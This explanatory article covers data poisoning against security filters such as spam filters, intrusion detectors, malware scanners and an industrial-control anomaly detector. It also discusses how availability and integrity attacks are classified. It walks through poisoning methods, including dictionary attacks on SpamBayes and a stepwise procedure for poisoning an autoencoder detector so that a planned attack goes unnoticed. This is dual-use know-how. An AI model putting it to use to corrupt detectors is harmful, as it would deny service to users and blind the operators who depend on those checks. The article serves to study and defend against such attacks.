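# Poisoning as an attack on availability: manipulating the training data of spam filters, intrusion detectors and malware scanners

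## How do security filters learn from data, and what is poisoning?

Data poisoning is an attack that changes what a machine-learning system learns by inserting or altering examples in its training data. Suppose an office runs a spam filter that relearns each week from all the mail its staff have received. An attacker sends the office a batch of junk messages containing thousands of ordinary words, such as "meeting", "invoice" and "Thursday". Because the messages are junk, they enter the training data correctly labelled as spam. After the next weekly update, the filter treats "meeting" and "invoice" as signs of spam and begins to discard real mail about meetings and invoices. The attacker did this just by sending email, without needing a password or touching the filter's software.

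In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. Their paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, named it the dictionary attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first poisoning attacks to that work and to a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms. Both targets were security filters, programs that screen mail, traffic or files for harmful content.

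### Training, scores and thresholds

A two-class filter sorts its inputs into harmful and harmless. Its owner starts with a training set of past examples, each labelled with the correct class. People may label the examples by hand, or the owner may run a suspect item on a test machine and watch what it does. A learning algorithm then searches the rules it can express for one that makes few errors on those examples. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sets out the usual formulation, in which the algorithm minimises the sum of two terms. One is the total loss, a number that grows with each wrong answer on the training set. The other is a penalty on complicated rules, which discourages the algorithm from memorising quirks of the training examples.

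SpamBayes does something simpler, and its arithmetic is worth following because later attacks exploit it directly. The filter splits each message into tokens, mostly words, and compares how common each token is in spam and in ham, the trade's word for legitimate email. If *p* is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain a word, and *q* the share of ham messages that contain it, the word's raw spam score is

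P = p / (p + q)

A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 18% of ham scores 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18), or 0.1. With the percentages reversed, it scores 0.9.

A word that has turned up only once or twice is flimsy evidence, so SpamBayes pulls its raw score towards a preset value *x*. With *n* for the number of training messages that contain the word, and *k* for the weight that the designer gives to the preset value, the smoothed score is

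f = (k·x + n·P) / (k + n)

With *x* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, for example, a word seen in a single message, which was spam, has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75. Once the word has appeared in nine messages, all spam, its smoothed score reaches 0.95.

To judge a new message, the filter picks out its most telling tokens and combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. The result is a message score

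I = (1 + H − S) / 2

Here *H* is close to 1 when the tokens' scores are all high, and *S* is close to 1 when they are all low. For *m* tokens, *H* is one minus the chi-square distribution function with 2*m* degrees of freedom, evaluated at −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the scores. *S* is the same with each score *f* replaced by 1 − *f*. A message full of spam words therefore scores near 1, a message full of ham words scores near 0, and a message with strong evidence in both directions scores near the middle.

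A filter turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, which separates the scores it lets pass from those it stops. SpamBayes has two thresholds, which the user can change. By default, it labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues point out that too much unsure mail is almost as troublesome as mistakes, since the user has to sort it by hand. Most of the literature nonetheless works with two classes. Barreno and colleagues justify this by observing that most systems in practice make one fundamental distinction, between messages the user will see and those the user never will.

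Any such line produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless input that the filter treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. The invented counts below are for a filter that has processed 1,000 messages.

| | Filter blocks | Filter delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 spam messages | 380 | 20 (false negatives) |
| 600 legitimate messages | 6 (false positives) | 594 |

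This filter is right 97.4% of the time. It misses 5% of the spam and loses 1% of the legitimate mail. If the owner lowers the threshold, the filter will catch some of the 20 missed spam messages but discard more than 6 good ones. Raising it will save some of the good messages but let more spam through. The best setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. Unwanted advertisements waste a few seconds, while a lost message might have been a customer's order. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it weights both mistakes equally.

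### What the different filters take in and do

Spam filters learn which features of a message's headers and body are associated with spam, and move messages they classify as spam into a separate folder that people rarely open. SpamBayes relies only on its learned scores. SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, combines the output of the same type of learning component with other checks.

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that flags hostile activity on a network or computer. A signature-based IDS compares packets or log entries with a list of signatures, which are patterns that mark an item as malicious, such as a string of bytes from a known worm. When it finds a match, it alerts an administrator. An intrusion prevention system also blocks the activity. Traditionally, human analysts write the signatures and the system itself learns nothing. Other programs learn new signatures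 automatically from captured attack traffic, which is useful because worms can spread faster than analysts can write signatures. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) covers both detection and prevention systems. It is still NIST's final text on the subject, as a 2012 draft revision was never finalized.

Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like, without being given examples of attacks. They build a profile from activity observed over a training period, often of days or weeks, and raise an alarm when something deviates from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) examines a detector that monitors traffic volume on the links of a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few directions in which they mostly vary together, and flags traffic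 volumes that those directions fail to account for. It can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it relies on the strong assumption that the traffic in the training period was clean.

A malware scanner examines files, mainly executable programs. It may analyse a file's bytes and readable text without running it, or it may run the program and record its API calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to write to a file. The scanner learns from labelled examples of malicious and benign programs which combinations of features indicate malware, and it stops or quarantines what it classifies as malicious. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, note that classifiers in this field usually use more than one type of feature, and that the raw data is unwieldy, with executables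 ranging from several kilobytes to several gigabytes.

A firewall admits or refuses traffic between networks according to rules. Administrators usually write these rules, but a learning firewall infers some of them from the traffic it observes. Barreno and colleagues describe how Autograph, a worm-signature generator from 2004, infers such rules. It first identifies machines that behave as if infected, particularly by scanning the network for other machines. It then infers blocking rules from patterns in those machines' traffic. Each rule applies to any traffic that matches its pattern, including traffic from machines that Autograph never suspected.

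Who a false positive affects depends on how the filter acts on its verdict. A false alarm from an IDS wastes an analyst's time, while the same mistake by a firewall or prevention system cuts off a user's connection, quite possibly without the user finding out why.

### Why filters have to keep learning

Low error on old examples is useful only if new data resemble the old. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the training data and the data the filter later classifies come from the same probability distribution. Nobody can count the errors a filter will make on next month's mail, so the learning algorithm minimises errors on the training set instead. If the two sets of data come from different distributions, training error may be a poor guide to future error.

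In security, the data a filter sees in use usually diverge from its training data sooner or later. A firm takes on a client in a new line of business and its mail fills with unfamiliar words, or a software update changes the pattern of calls that a harmless program makes. Such change, in legitimate or hostile data, is called drift. Hostile data also drift because attackers deliberately change them to avoid detection. Rosenberg and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where with few exceptions no real opponent exists, while a ransomware developer earns nothing if the scanner stops the ransomware from running. A filter that is not updated will therefore tend to make more errors of both kinds, missing new kinds of spam and misjudging new kinds of honest mail.

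The usual remedy is to retrain periodically on new input, which Huang and colleagues describe as typical for spam filtering, network intrusion detection and virus detection. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an organisation that retrains its mail filter weekly. Some anomaly detectors instead adjust their profile continuously as traffic arrives.

Retraining needs fresh examples, which come from a stream of mail, packets or files that strangers can write to. Nelson and colleagues' contamination assumption is that the attacker can get some of their own data into the victim's training set. They assume a fairly limited attacker, who can write any message body but not arbitrary headers, and whose messages the victim always labels as spam. The attacker has no access to the rest of the training set and cannot choose the labels. Careful labelling does not stop the attack on the office mail,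 because the attack messages are already labelled correctly.

### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can violate the stationarity assumption by interfering with the data that a filter trains on or with the data that it judges afterwards. NIST separates attacks at the training stage, when the algorithm produces the model, from attacks at the deployment stage, when the finished model makes predictions on new data. Poisoning, which the early literature calls a causative attack, takes place at the training stage. In evasion, which takes place at the deployment stage, the attacker leaves the training data alone and disguises an input so that the trained model misjudges it.

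Suppose a spammer wants to get the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", an example from Barreno and colleagues, past a word-counting filter. One way is to evade the filter by replacing words that are common in spam with rarer synonyms until the message's score falls below the threshold. This changes the message but not the filter.

To poison the filter, the spammer sends innocent-looking messages some time before the campaign, using the same words as the pitch in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two texts. If the owner's next retraining includes the innocent version as ham, the scores of all those words drop, and the real pitch then passes unaltered. In the attack on the office, by contrast, the attacker's messages went in as spam and raised the scores of ordinary words.

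The evading spammer needs a way to find out whether the disguise worked, and may sell less with a pitch full of odd synonyms. The poisoning spammer needs retraining to happen between the preparatory messages and the campaign, and will struggle with words such as "Viagra" that already point very strongly to spam. A successful disguise gets one message or one family of messages through, while a poisoned filter keeps misclassifying everybody's mail that contains the affected words until someone retrains it on clean data. Huang and colleagues, who studied poisoning because they found it more compelling, reported in 2011 that the known attacks by real spammers on deployed filters tended to be evasion.

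### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) sets out the three traditional goals of computer security. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access to information and on its disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". On a mail server, an intruder breaches confidentiality by reading other people's messages, integrity by rewriting them, and availability by stopping them from arriving.

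Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have adopted the same three goals. According to NIST, they tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality", and they use the word both for leaks of the training data and for leaks about the model itself, such as its internal parameters.

Integrity is the hardest of the three to define. Security engineers often divide it into data integrity, which requires that information change only in authorised ways, and system integrity, which requires that a system do its intended job without unauthorised manipulation. Under either definition, the poisoned office filter looks like an integrity problem first, because someone has tampered with what it learned. But Nelson and colleagues classify the attack as one on availability because of the effect the staff notice, which is that their mail has stopped coming.

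## Why is poisoning classed as an attack on availability?

The label comes from a scheme for classifying attacks on learning systems that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2006 and revised in 2010. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked whether an attacker could get a particular intrusion past a learned detector, and whether an attacker could degrade the detector so badly that its administrators would have to switch it off. An attacker might pursue either aim by tampering with training data, so the scheme records what the attacker can influence separately from the resulting harm.

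### The three axes

The scheme classifies attacks along three axes. *Influence* is what the attacker can reach. A causative attack poisons the training data, while an exploratory attack works on the finished model, for instance by probing it with test inputs or evading it. *Security violation* is the kind of harm, either to integrity or to availability. *Specificity* is how narrowly the attack is aimed. A targeted attack is aimed at one input or a few, while an indiscriminate one is aimed at a broad class, such as all the mail a firm receives. Barreno and colleagues treat every axis as a spectrum, especially specificity.

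Three axes with two values each make eight classes. The attack on the office mail is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. An attacker who only wanted the office to miss one supplier's bid would fill the junk messages with words from that bid. That attack would be targeted, but still causative and aimed at availability.

The 2010 version also restates the scheme as a game. The defender moves first and chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses how to alter the inputs that the finished filter will judge and, in a causative attack, how to alter the training data as well. After training has produced a filter *f*, both sides add up the cost of its decisions:

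total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The sum runs over the inputs *x* that the filter judges, each with true class *y*, and *C* is the defender's loss from each decision. Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The influence axis determines what the attacker can do, and the other two axes describe where the loss is high. It is high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. A targeted attack concentrates the loss on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it widely. The loss from an error doesn't depend on how the attacker caused it.

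### Why false positives deny service

According to Barreno and colleagues (2010), a security filter has two goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and a false negative defeats it by letting something malicious in. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation. False positives tend to defeat this goal because "the learner itself denies benign instances".

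A typical denial-of-service attack overloads or breaks something that users depend on, often by flooding a server with requests. A filter can already block traffic between users and a service, so an attacker who can change what it blocks can deny service without breaking anything. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's sales traffic as intrusions. The competitor's web store would still be running, with capacity to spare, but the orders would not reach it.

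This argument applies to filters that block what they flag, not to an intrusion detection system that only raises alerts. Poisoning can still deprive the owner of such a system, because administrators may give up and disable it, which the 2006 paper names as a possible purpose of the attack. Huang and colleagues describe the same outcome for spam filters. A user who keeps losing good mail is likely to turn the filter off and will then see the spammer's advertisements, which is the spammer's aim in attacking availability.

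Poisoning suits attacks on availability better than evasion does. An attacker using evasion can disguise only their own inputs, whereas false positives usually affect other people's. In the SpamBayes experiments, as Huang and colleagues note, the attacker has no control over the legitimate messages that the filter later classifies. The attacker therefore has to change the filter to get those messages rejected.

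An attacker who can't influence the training data can still deny service, but rarely has a reason to target the learning component. Barreno and colleagues found few such attacks and suspected that other methods work better. For example, a spammer can put the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam campaign. Bounced messages, vacation replies and angry complaints will bury the victim's real mail, whether or not the victim has a learning filter.

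They also imagine two ways of exploiting the learner without poisoning it. An attacker could send intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine, so that a prevention system blocks that machine. Or an attacker could send many messages with pictures to a spam filter that analyses images slowly, which would delay everyone's mail even if the filter classified every message correctly. NIST lists a similar, more recent attack, the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker sends a model inputs that make it use far more time and energy than usual.

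### Poisoning that lets spam through

Poisoning can also violate integrity, as in the earlier example of the spammer who sends innocent messages ahead of a sales pitch. Barreno and colleagues call this attack "the spam foretold" and its availability counterpart "the rogue filter". Both rely on the attacker's ability to get messages into the next round of training.

With the same amount of work, an attacker can help spam get past SpamBayes or cause it to block legitimate mail, depending on the class in which the attacker's messages enter training. Suppose a training set has 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and "watch" occurs in 90 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. If 50 of the attacker's messages containing "watch" enter the training set as legitimate, the score falls to about 0.61, and spam containing the word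 is more likely to get through. If "invoice" has the opposite counts, its score is 0.1. Adding 50 messages that contain "invoice" as spam raises its score to about 0.39, and legitimate mail containing the word is more likely to be blocked.

The "spam foretold" attack can also be targeted or indiscriminate. It is targeted if the spammer has one fixed pitch and needs the filter to accept that exact message, and indiscriminate if the spammer has hundreds of variants of the pitch and needs the filter to miss just one, whichever it is.

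Researchers have demonstrated both harms on real detectors. Barreno and colleagues survey experiments that poisoned Polygraph, a program that learns signatures for worms, in both ways. Huang and colleagues poisoned the backbone-traffic detector described earlier by adding extra traffic during its training period, so that it would overlook a later flood. They class this as an integrity attack because it raised the detector's false negative rate. The flood it missed was a denial-of-service attack, so the network behind the detector suffered an availability violation.

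### Narrow and broad senses of availability

The Berkeley group used more than one definition of an availability attack. In the 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues define it as an attack that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable", and they call it a broader class of attack than an integrity attack. The 2010 paper narrows the definition to denial of service, usually through false positives. Huang and colleagues' 2011 paper gives both definitions in the same section, with the 2006 wording in a list and the 2010 wording in the explanation below it.

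An attack on availability in the narrow sense makes a model refuse legitimate input, while one in the broad sense makes the model useless. An attack that causes a spam filter to block nearly everything meets both definitions. An attack that causes the filter to let nearly everything through meets only the broad one, because the filter is useless but still accepts legitimate mail.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2018 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, defines availability attacks as those in which legitimate users lose access to the model's meaningful outputs or to features of the system itself. An attacker might make the outputs less reliable, slow the system down or cut off access. The survey adds that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the system and environment in which the model operates.

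The same survey classifies induced false positives in a face recognition system as an attack on integrity. In such a system, a positive result is a match, so a false positive can admit an impostor. The Berkeley group's link between false positives and availability holds only where a positive result causes something to be blocked, as in a spam filter or an intrusion prevention system.

By 2025 the broad sense had become the standard one for poisoning. NIST's taxonomy still defines attacks on availability in general much as the statute does, as disrupting other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. But it divides poisoning attacks by how much of the model's behaviour they affect. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all inputs, whereas poisoning that affects a small set of chosen inputs is classed as an attack on integrity.

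NIST classes two main types of data poisoning as attacks on integrity. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few particular inputs. Backdoor poisoning adds a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data to teach the model the trigger, and access to later inputs to insert it.

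In effect, NIST has moved the boundary between integrity and availability from the Berkeley scheme's second axis, the direction of the error, to its third, the number of inputs affected. Four ways of poisoning a mail filter show where the two classifications differ.

| Effect of the poisoning | Narrow sense (2010) | NIST's poisoning classes (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks most legitimate mail | Availability | Availability |
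| Blocks one supplier's bid | Availability | Integrity |
| Lets most spam through | Integrity | Availability |
| Lets one chosen spam message through | Integrity | Integrity |

The blocked bid is the hardest example to classify. Someone has lost timely and reliable access to a message, so NIST's general definition would make this an availability attack, but its account of targeted poisoning classes it as an integrity attack. There is also no obvious number of inputs at which a targeted attack becomes indiscriminate. NIST classes attacks on an entire subpopulation of inputs as targeted poisoning, even though they may affect many people.

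Classifying attacks by breadth helps a defender decide what to look for. According to NIST, an owner can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, because the attack worsens them considerably. Targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. For example, a spam filter that has learned to block one supplier's bid can still do well on every routine test.

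Image research uses "availability attack" in a different sense. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies people who alter their own pictures so that others cannot usefully train on them without permission. The changes are too small to see, but a model trained on the altered pictures does badly on ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues found that the added patterns act as shortcuts. They are simple and match the labels, so the model learns them and neglects what the pictures show. A plain linear model could fit the patterns from four such methods with over 90% accuracy, against 49.9% for the clean images. The "attacker" here is a data owner protecting their property by making the data unavailable for training, so the term has little to do with users being refused a service.

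### Equal accuracy, different harm

Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages before it is poisoned. Attack A poisons the filter so that it blocks 1,800 of the legitimate messages, while attack B instead makes it admit 1,800 of the spam messages.

| | Legitimate mail delivered | Spam delivered | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the attack | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
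| After attack A | 3,200 | 0 | 82% |
| After attack B | 5,000 | 1,800 | 82% |
| Filter switched off | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

Both attacks lower accuracy by 18 percentage points, so an owner who monitors only accuracy cannot tell them apart. They are also equivalent under a definition of availability based on overall degradation. In the narrow sense, only A violates availability, because more than a third of the legitimate mail does not arrive. Under B, all the legitimate mail arrives, but about a quarter of the mail users receive is now spam.

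The last row matters because an owner can always turn the filter off. After attack B, the filter still removes 3,200 spam messages without losing any good mail, so it is still better than no filter. After attack A, the filter stops all 5,000 spam messages but loses 1,800 good ones. The owner is better off without it if one lost message does more harm than about 2.8 delivered spam messages (5,000 divided by 1,800), as it surely does for most offices. Accuracy would mislead these offices, because it drops from 82% to 50% when they turn the filter off, even though they are better off.

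This comparison gives some support to the narrow sense. The broad sense is about making a model useless, but false positives can make a filter worse than having none. False negatives alone can't do that to a spam filter, leaving aside the cost of running it and the false confidence it may give. For an intrusion detector, that false confidence could be the greater danger. Barreno and colleagues warn that users may abandon a system if they notice it failing, but that the risks can be even greater if they don't notice.

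### The poisoned industrial detector

NIST illustrates availability poisoning with several attacks on security software. The SpamBayes attack fits both senses, because it blocks legitimate mail and makes the filter useless. An attack on Polygraph fits only the broad sense. According to Papernot and colleagues, it prevented the program from learning meaningful signatures. Worms would then go undetected, even if no harmless traffic were blocked. The worst fit is the poisoning of detectors for attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment in factories and power plants. NIST describes an attacker poisoning such a detector through corrupted sensors so that real attacks later go undetected.

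That description matches an attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020). The attacker controls one or more sensors and might want, for example, to report that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the control system keeps filling it until it overflows. An unpoisoned detector would flag the reported level as abnormal.

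The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version of it. It reproduces familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. At each moment the detector compares each sensor's reading with the reproduced one and takes the largest difference. It raises an alarm only if that difference stays above a threshold, τ, throughout a short time window, so a single spike doesn't set it off.

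Because normal readings drift, the operator retrains the detector periodically on recent data. Only data that raised no alarm goes into the training set, so the attacker cannot simply start reporting an empty tank. The poisoned readings have to move towards that report in steps small enough to pass. Kravchik and colleagues automate this with a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Train the detector on the clean data and the poisoned readings accepted so far.
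2. Check whether the planned attack still triggers an alarm. If it doesn't, and clean data raises no alarm either, stop.
3. Otherwise, calculate which change to the poisoned readings would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack, and make that change.
4. If the changed readings trigger an alarm, go back to the last version that passed, add it to the training data and continue in smaller steps.

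They assume that the attacker knows the detector's internal parameters and retraining schedule. This is a strong assumption, which they defend by noting that state-sponsored groups often attack such systems. They report that the method worked on both synthetic and real industrial data.

The conditions for success can be written compactly. If D is the clean training data, the attacker looks for poisoned readings, P, that minimise

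L(planned attack, w), where w results from training on D and P together

subject to

g(P, w) ≤ τ and g(V, w) ≤ τ

Here *w* is the detector's learned parameters, *L* is its reproduction error on the planned attack, *g* is the score it compares with the threshold, and V is a set of normal readings held back for checking. The condition on V requires that normal readings not set off the alarm, so an attack that caused many false positives would fail by the attacker's own standard.

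The narrow sense of availability therefore doesn't apply, since the attacker takes care that nothing legitimate is refused or even flagged. The broad sense doesn't fit either, because the attacker wants the detector to miss one planned attack and otherwise behave normally, which is very close to NIST's own account of targeted poisoning. The poisoned detector may well miss other attacks too, but the attacker doesn't need it to.

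It is clearer to say that the attacker violates the detector's integrity and, through it, the plant's availability. One could defend NIST's choice on the grounds that an overflowing tank may shut down the plant and cut off its customers' supply. This is reasonable to consider, since Papernot and colleagues hold that availability belongs to the whole system. But many intrusions put something out of service, and by the same reasoning any detector that misses one of them has suffered an availability attack. The flood that Huang and colleagues taught their traffic detector to miss would also have to be reclassified.

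The classification also affects what the operator does next. NIST advises that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, but that would be poor guidance here. An operator who tested the poisoned detector on normal readings would find nothing wrong, because the attacker has already checked that it passes that test.

### Is all poisoning a breach of integrity?

A more basic objection is that every poisoning attack violates integrity, whatever its effect on users, because it tampers with what the model learns. Papernot and colleagues come close to this position. They describe poisoning as changing the training set to move the model's decision boundaries, "thus targeting the learning system's integrity", and they discuss poisoning attacks under that heading, although they accept that an attacker with unlimited control over training could make a system completely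 unavailable.

As a result, surveys class the same experiments differently. The attack that kept Polygraph from learning meaningful signatures comes under integrity in the 2018 survey and under availability in NIST's. So does label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels training examples.

A defender of the Berkeley scheme would reply that it separates integrity from availability attacks by the harm they do, and already records the means on the influence axis. If tampering with training data were enough to make an attack an integrity violation, every causative attack would be one. The two classes for causative attacks on availability would be empty, leaving six of the eight classes. More importantly, the label would no longer distinguish an office that is losing its customers' orders from one that is receiving too much spam. Those offices face different losses and would want different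 filter thresholds.

The objection is also weaker than it looks in the case of the office filter. The attacker did not breach data integrity, because they never altered a stored record and the office itself added their messages to the training set. A check for unauthorised changes to the files would have found nothing. The attack did violate system integrity, because an outsider manipulated the filter so that it no longer did its job.

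An attack can violate both integrity and availability, and traditional computer security does not require classing it as only one. Papernot and colleagues observe that attackers often use similar means for either goal. In the office's case, the attack violates the integrity of the filter and the availability of the mail service. Retraining the filter without the attacker's messages repairs the filter, but it does not recover an order that a customer has already placed elsewhere.

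## Why do spam filters and intrusion detectors attract training-data manipulation?

The firm that receives the customer's order gains from the filter's mistake, and another firm in its position might pay someone to cause such a mistake. Security filters attract poisoning because outsiders can cause these mistakes with few resources, and some outsiders profit from them.

Five conditions make a learning system a target for training-data manipulation. Outsiders supply part of the training data, and the owner has to keep retraining on it because of drift. The labels come from people or systems outside the owner's control. The system's verdict blocks something, and someone gains when the verdict is wrong. Many learning systems meet two or three of these conditions, but a mail filter that learns from its users' reports meets all five.

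### Five conditions that invite poisoning

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so the owner of a mail filter cannot choose who contributes to its training data. Nor can the owner of an intrusion detector that learns from whatever traffic reaches the network. Six years before the first poisoning attack that NIST records, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) listed as a drawback of anomaly detectors that an attacker might train one to classify hostile activity as normal. By contrast, a bottling plant that trains a camera to spot cracked glass uses only pictures from its own production line. A saboteur would have to get into the plant to tamper with them, and could then do more damage by breaking equipment.

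An attacker who can contribute data gains little if the owner trains the filter only once, because the attacker would have to act before the filter went into service, perhaps before knowing that it existed. In the three real-world poisoning incidents that NIST describes, the attackers prepared their data after the model's release and counted on its owner to keep updating it. Mail and network traffic change so fast that owners have to keep retraining. People write digits much as they did twenty years ago, so the operator of a machine that reads handwritten postcodes can train it on a vetted collection of examples and use the result for years.

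New examples also need labels. A large mail provider can't pay people to read millions of messages a day, so many providers ask their users instead. Novell's *Creating HAM and SPAM Reporting Policy*, part of the manual for a mail gateway, describes a link that an administrator can attach to messages. When a user clicks it, the gateway adds the message to its training data as spam. A disgruntled employee could click the link on every message from one supplier. Another source of labels is the honeypot, a decoy mailbox or machine that no honest person has reason to contact. Its owner treats everything it receives as hostile, so an attacker who recognises one can send it ordinary business mail, which the owner will label as spam.

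Owners of malware scanners often take their labels from other vendors. In an example from NIST, attackers submit files to a threat intelligence platform, a service that collects suspicious samples, and antivirus signatures then supply the labels. The attackers don't choose these labels but may be able to predict them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview of abuse seen at Google, reports that underground services let customers test their files against every antivirus product before releasing them.

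Careful labelling by hand removes much of this opportunity. Barreno and colleagues think that when the owner labels the data this way, it is sometimes safe to assume the attacker cannot choose the labels. A hospital whose own radiologists label its scans is one example. Hand labelling would not have protected the office with the poisoned mail filter, though, because the attacker's messages were already labelled correctly.

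To disrupt a service, poisoning also requires that a wrong verdict have consequences, as it does when a firewall cuts off a connection. An attacker who corrupted the training data of a program that suggests subject headings for library books would inconvenience the librarian who accepts or rejects the suggestions, but every book would still reach the shelves.

The attacker also needs a motive. A hypothetical app that collects birdsong recordings could meet the other four conditions without providing one. Strangers upload the recordings, volunteers label them, the developers retrain the model every spring to keep up with new phones and microphones, and the app rejects any recording it classifies as fake. But nobody makes money when the app rejects a genuine recording. Access to the data, regular retraining and cheap labels make an attack feasible, while blocking and gain make it worthwhile.

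### Who gains when a filter refuses harmless input?

A spammer who makes a filter block good mail hopes that its owner will turn it off. Every other spammer would benefit equally without doing any of the work, which weakens the motive. A large webmail provider is also unlikely to turn its filter off, however badly it performs, because its engineers can restore an earlier version. The attack makes more sense against a small office that runs its own filter, or against a person who can disable theirs with one click.

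Someone bidding for a contract has a better reason to poison the buyer's spam filter. They only need it to block one message, from one rival, before a deadline. The whole gain goes to the attacker, who keeps it even if the buyer repairs the filter after awarding the contract. The rival may never find out, because buyers often leave losing bids unanswered.

In Barreno and colleagues' example, a merchant wants a security system to block a competitor's sales traffic. This attacker needs the errors to continue for longer but can accept fewer of them. The competitor's engineers would notice within minutes if its web store went down completely, but if a filter refuses one order in fifty, the loss looks like a slow month of sales.

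An attacker can gain more by blocking election mail than by blocking a business's orders. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) examines an attack that poisons online voters' spam filters so that they silently suppress mail from the voting system. Denial of service against an online election is usually easy to detect, but this attack is not, because the voting system keeps running. An attacker who could guess people's political leanings might poison only the filters of one candidate's supporters. Some of them would then miss their invitation to vote, which could change the result even if every vote cast was counted correctly.

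Bursztein adds revenge to this list, along with camouflage, which is easier to overlook. He reports many cases in which attackers used fake activity to promote other people's legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get the innocent owners penalised. For example, the owner of a photograph with hundreds of fake likes may not have bought any of them.

### Why a small rise in false alarms can ruin an intrusion detector

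False positives can also do serious harm when a detector raises alerts but blocks nothing. Attacks make up a tiny share of the activity on most networks, so even a detector that rarely errs on harmless activity can raise far more false alarms than true ones. People tend to neglect the rarity of what they are looking for, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who do by about a hundred to one.

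He then applies the reasoning to an imaginary computer site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The site logs 1,000,000 records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the records are hostile. Let *b* be the share of records that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile records that the detector flags, and *r* its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless records that it flags. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alarms that are true:

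true share = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·r)

At this site *b* is 0.00002. The table is calculated for a detector that flags all 20 hostile records, so *d* is 1, which is better than any real detector could reliably achieve.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
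| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 98% of this detector's alarms would be false. The share of attacks it catches matters much less. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, 58% of its alarms would be real if it flagged only 70% of the hostile records, compared with 67% if it flagged all of them.

Axelsson lowers the numbers by treating ten related records as one event. A false alarm rate of 0.1% then produces 100 false alarms a day, along with two true ones. Checking them all at five minutes each would still take more than eight hours. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

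Poisoning can move a detector down this table with little effect on its accuracy. Suppose the detector starts in the top row, with 10 false alarms a day, and the attacker's data causes it to flag one more harmless record in every thousand. False alarms rise to about 1,010 a day, and the share of alarms that are true falls from 67% to 2%, while accuracy falls only from 99.999% to about 99.9%. An attacker who hid attacks instead, leaving false alarms at 10, would have to conceal about 99% of the hostile records to reduce the true share to 2%.

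This complicates NIST's advice that an owner can usually spot availability poisoning in standard performance measures. The attack would barely change accuracy but would sharply reduce precision (the share of alarms that are true), which is one of the measures NIST says to watch. But an owner can calculate precision only if someone has checked which alarms were true, and the staff at this site are about to stop checking.

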